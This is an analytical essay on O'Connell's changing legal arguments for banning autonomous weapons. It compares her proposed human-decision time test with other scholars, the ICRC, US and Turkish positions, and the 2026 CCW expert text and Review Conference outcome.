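In 2014 O'Connell found support in existing law for requiring a human decision, but wrote that the legal case "is based on inference and analogy" and that the core norm "will be a new one". She wanted to draw on every source of international law to create that norm. A treaty was the main route, though she thought negotiations could go a long way towards creating a customary rule even if they failed to produce a treaty.

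By 2023 O'Connell held that existing principles were "fully sufficient" to make the use of these weapons unlawful, and that an express ban was "not a necessity", because natural law norms already applied. She thought a treaty would still be useful for educating engineers and the people who buy their inventions. In her view, the prohibition on the use of force and the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law are peremptory norms, which no new treaty, custom or reinterpretation can weaken. She also criticised the argument that a new technology needs its own rules, which she believed had helped push states to accept new weapons regardless of the law. In 2014 she had herself proposed a new rule for a new technology, though hers would have banned the weapons rather than regulated them.

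Her reading of the Pentagon's directive also changed. In 2014 she cited its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as evidence of a developing consensus, but in 2023 she cited it as an attempt to "water down" the commander's duty to oversee operations.

The directive's wording had hardly changed. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 version keeps the sentence, replacing "shall" with "will", and that neither version explains what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. An official told the Department of Defense's news service that the update was "a clarification, not a major change". By 2023, however, O'Connell had the government's interpretation that "broader human involvement" was enough, which she quotes from a congressional primer. This is a good reason to stop treating the directive as support for her norm, but the 2012 wording already allowed that interpretation.

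It is unclear whether the Defense Department has updated the directive since January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed in March 2026 as the date of the latest update. On June 5, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and the deadline fell in early September.

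The department's other conduct also makes its position weaker evidence for the norm. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

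### Can the two positions be reconciled?

O'Connell's 2014 and later views on whether a ban needs a treaty can be partly reconciled. Treaties sometimes put into writing what states already regard as unlawful, and a treaty could settle details that general principles leave open, such as the time limit and the exception for defensive weapons. O'Connell also had a basis for her later view in 2014, when she listed peremptory norms among the sources she would draw on and said that current law reflects moral necessity. On this reading, she became more confident about what those norms require and changed little else.

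But if a core norm "will be" new, it cannot have been in force all along. The 2023 argument also still depends on inference. The peremptory norms she cites concern the use of force, the right to life and the protections in combat, and none of them covers who or what must make the decision. To derive a ban on autonomous weapons from these norms, she must add the premise that lawful killing requires a human conscience, or that the weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully. Both premises are contested, and calling the underlying norms peremptory does not strengthen either one.

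Someone who rejects natural law would ask where states have accepted the prohibition. They could still accept peremptory norms, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as norms that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as allowing no exceptions. The ban on aggression arguably meets this test, but a ban on autonomous weapons does not, because O'Connell herself says that China, Russia and the United States have worked together to prevent one.

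Schmitt and Thurnher judge a weapon's lawfulness by asking whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether its user can direct it at military targets, and whether the user can control its effects. Autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail any of these tests, so they conclude that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class, though particular models or uses may be.

A critic who rejects natural law might have to take the Martens Clause more seriously, because states accepted its wording. Under the clause, which dates from 1899 and now appears in Additional Protocol I, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. Human Rights Watch has argued that lawyers should assess new weapons under the clause. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that it only fills gaps, and that treaties and custom now leave very few of them. They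 consider it exceptionally unlikely that a future weapon would comply with all the other rules and still be unlawful under the clause. Surprisingly, O'Connell does not rely on it in either piece, though it would give her a better answer to these critics than natural law does.

The 2014 position is easier to defend to a government lawyer because it does not claim that a rule many states reject already binds them. Its weakness is that a state could cite failed negotiations as evidence that no prohibition exists. Under O'Connell's later view, the weapons would remain unlawful even if negotiations failed.

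## How the ban debate and the United Nations talks compare with her proposal

O'Connell's chapter appeared when many people were making similar arguments, so its influence is hard to isolate. Schmitt and Thurnher published a year before it, so their objections cannot be a response to it. Heller, like Shany and Shereshevsky, writes about the general case for a ban. Their arguments are relevant to O'Connell's premises, but they are not an assessment of the time test, which she called "a novel form of arms control".

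There is also little reason to credit her with the text that came out of the United Nations talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired them from 2024 to 2026, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he had put the text together from proposals and positions that states brought forward, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He thanked academia in general but named no scholar. Where the text resembles her rule, it is more likely that both draw on the same debate.

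### Asaro and "meaningful human control"

The philosopher Peter Asaro made a closely related argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that international humanitarian law's rules on distinguishing fighters from civilians, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement. He also argued that the rights to life and due process imply a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in every case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate.

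Asaro's test is whether a person has assessed the particular attack, while O'Connell's is how recently a person decided on it. A cruise missile on a four-hour flight to a chosen building would presumably pass Asaro's test but fail a strict time limit, while a loitering munition on a two-hour search would fail both.

Asaro's version has a stronger legal basis because it starts from rules that states accept, while O'Connell said in 2014 that the core norm would be new. She had moved closer to him by 2023, when she held that existing law already forbade these weapons. But Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that people must make the difficult judgements, and think people can make them in advance. Asaro can rule that out only if IHL requires human judgement "in every case", and it is not clear that it does.

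Campaigners settled on a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013 when it called for such control over individual attacks. In 2016 it divided this into four elements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Because time is only one factor in this approach, a commander could perhaps compensate for a longer search by choosing an emptier area or a more distinctive target. O'Connell's rule would not allow this, at least for offensive weapons.

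This flexibility makes it easier for governments to endorse "meaningful human control" without changing what they do. O'Connell's "near-time" is also vague, but negotiators could define it as a number of minutes, which they couldn't do with "meaningful".

The campaign also now seeks a narrower ban than hers. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, supports "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and allow others under conditions. Her treaty would ban all offensive autonomous weapons.

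### What the experts agreed

The CCW's parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then referred the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss and draft text. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for thirty days over three years, working from a draft called the rolling text.

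It adopted its report on Friday, September 4, 2026, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish that evening. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday and puts the number of countries at nearly 130.

The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the definition, from paragraph 25, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without its operator stepping in, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

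The reference to loss of life is probably only a small difference from O'Connell's rule, which also covers attacks on property. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record shortly before the adoption that "is capable of" applies to everything after it. A missile that seeks out radars would then count if it could kill people, even when the radar station is empty.

The chair also recorded that the definition does not depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so. O'Connell would arguably give defensive systems more latitude than the definition, which makes no exception for them. A state could still use a defensive system lawfully, however, because meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal.

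The more important choice concerns targets. If an officer picks out a particular enemy formation and sends a weapon against it, then on the chair's reading the officer has chosen a specific group of targets, which by implication takes the weapon outside the definition. If the officer specifies only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members to attack, the definition still covers it. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) had already stated that setting a target's parameters does not exclude a system from the definition.

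So the experts did not accept that programming the targeting rules makes a weapon non-autonomous, which supports O'Connell against Schmitt and Thurnher. But their definition depends on who picks the target, not when, so it covers the loitering munition but not the cruise missile.

Sari's main worry is that the definition is too loose. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that only assists, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk! concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. That would be a problem for the GGE's text and a bigger one for O'Connell's proposal, which would ban a type of program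 loaded on a weapon.

### Rules for use, without a ban on the class

The December 2025 draft is a useful guide to the remaining clauses, but it is only a draft. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress, though it considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

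The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot otherwise be used in accordance with IHL. The law already forbids such weapons, autonomous or not. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft required human control but did not clearly prohibit systems that lack it. O'Connell would prohibit those systems because they lack human control.

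The draft relies mainly on its measures for human control. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which can be exercised through measures that include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements, as well as a means of deactivating the weapon. The limit on duration comes closest to O'Connell's time test. However, the draft sets no maximum, and what is appropriate depends on context, so a commander could justify six hours of operation over open sea but refuse ten minutes over a town.

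According to the chair, the adopted text also requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This partly answers O'Connell's 2023 complaint about "black box" systems. The requirement would be hard to meet for a weapon that might learn a new category of enemy after launch.

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The GGE's report also includes measures on responsibility. O'Connell would agree with the principle, but she wants the accountable person to make the decision to kill. The GGE's approach seems to require only that an accountable person decide to use the weapon.

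The two approaches differ sharply on the two-hour loitering munition. Suppose a commander sends it to search a stretch of desert for tanks. It meets the definition because it picks the tank itself. The draft's prohibitions don't cover it, provided it can tell tanks from other vehicles reliably enough. The commander has limited the type of target, the area and the time, and the munition can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack. If the operator can also call it off, and the commander is accountable for the launch, the draft appears to allow the attack, but O'Connell's rule forbids it.

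If the target were trucks and the area were a town, the draft might forbid the attack too, but because the commander could not foresee what the munition would hit, not because two hours had passed since anyone exercised conscience.

### Where the Red Cross, the United States and Turkey stand

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a stricter rule than the GGE's. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would regulate the rest, with limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Under this proposal, the munition targeting tanks could be lawful even though tanks have crews, but the same munition targeting infantry would be banned. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions no ban on targeting people.

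The ICRC's proposal seems the most promising alternative to O'Connell's. It protects much of what she cares about, since no machine would select a human being to kill, and negotiators can draft it without specifying how many minutes may pass between a human decision and a killing. But it would still let a machine attack a tank and kill its crew, and she would presumably ask why their deaths require less human conscience than an infantryman's. The ICRC also shares her reasons for acting early and, as she did, cites the ban on blinding lasers to show that preventive regulation can work.

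The United States has long objected even to the term "human control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its own directive. American officials have argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intent. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war centre, reports that at the March 2026 session several states pressed for binding language on judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. The United States again declined fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

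The adopted wording may reflect this pressure. The draft had the phrase "human judgement and control", but in September both the chair and the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment". That word order makes it less clear that the control has to be human.

Turkey joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. Turkey understood the several paragraphs on what states "must" do as restating duties each state already has, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also read one paragraph as permitting autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", which is more or less the idea O'Connell's chapter argues against.

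### Has negotiation created a customary rule?

Strictly speaking, nobody has yet tested O'Connell's prediction that negotiations could help build a customary ban even without producing a treaty, because the GGE had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. But states have stated their positions on the record for more than a decade, and lawyers look for such statements when deciding whether a custom exists.

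Some developments in the United Nations talks favour O'Connell's proposal. In 2025, 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text grew from over 40 to over 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 CCW parties among them.

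These numbers show that many governments want a rule, but customary law requires states to believe that the rule already binds them. In 1969 the International Court of Justice added that the practice behind a custom should include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For autonomous weapons, those states surely include the ones that build the weapons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

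Turkey said that its acceptance of the text did not acknowledge "settled rules of customary international law", and asked for its statement to be recorded. Such statements have a legal purpose, because a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can generally avoid being bound by it. Governments can use negotiations to build a custom, as O'Connell hoped, but also to prevent one.

Another problem for her prediction is the content of any rule that does emerge. If the GGE's text became customary law, states would have a duty to control how they use autonomous weapons, but not to give them up. A detailed agreement on how to use a weapon also implies that some uses are lawful, so the talks could make a customary ban less likely.

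A weaker version of the prediction is more plausible. Military lawyers may start to read the existing duty to take precautions in attack as requiring limits on area and duration, and may cite the GGE's report when they do. Even this is uncertain. According to a post on the Lieber Institute's site, the report does little more than reiterate existing IHL.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

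The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties in Geneva, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would not settle anything. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

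Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

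The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

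The parties now have a deadline and a text to work from, which the GGE lacked before, but this is well short of what O'Connell proposed. The accord, which any single party can still block, may be a protocol that binds the states that join it or a nonbinding political declaration.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for the land mine and cluster munition treaties that O'Connell cites as successes. Stop Killer Robots has urged them to start talks with any willing states, while Russia has called any other forum counterproductive. A treaty among willing states could come closer to the ban O'Connell proposes, but the large arms producers that resisted binding rules in November would probably not sign it.
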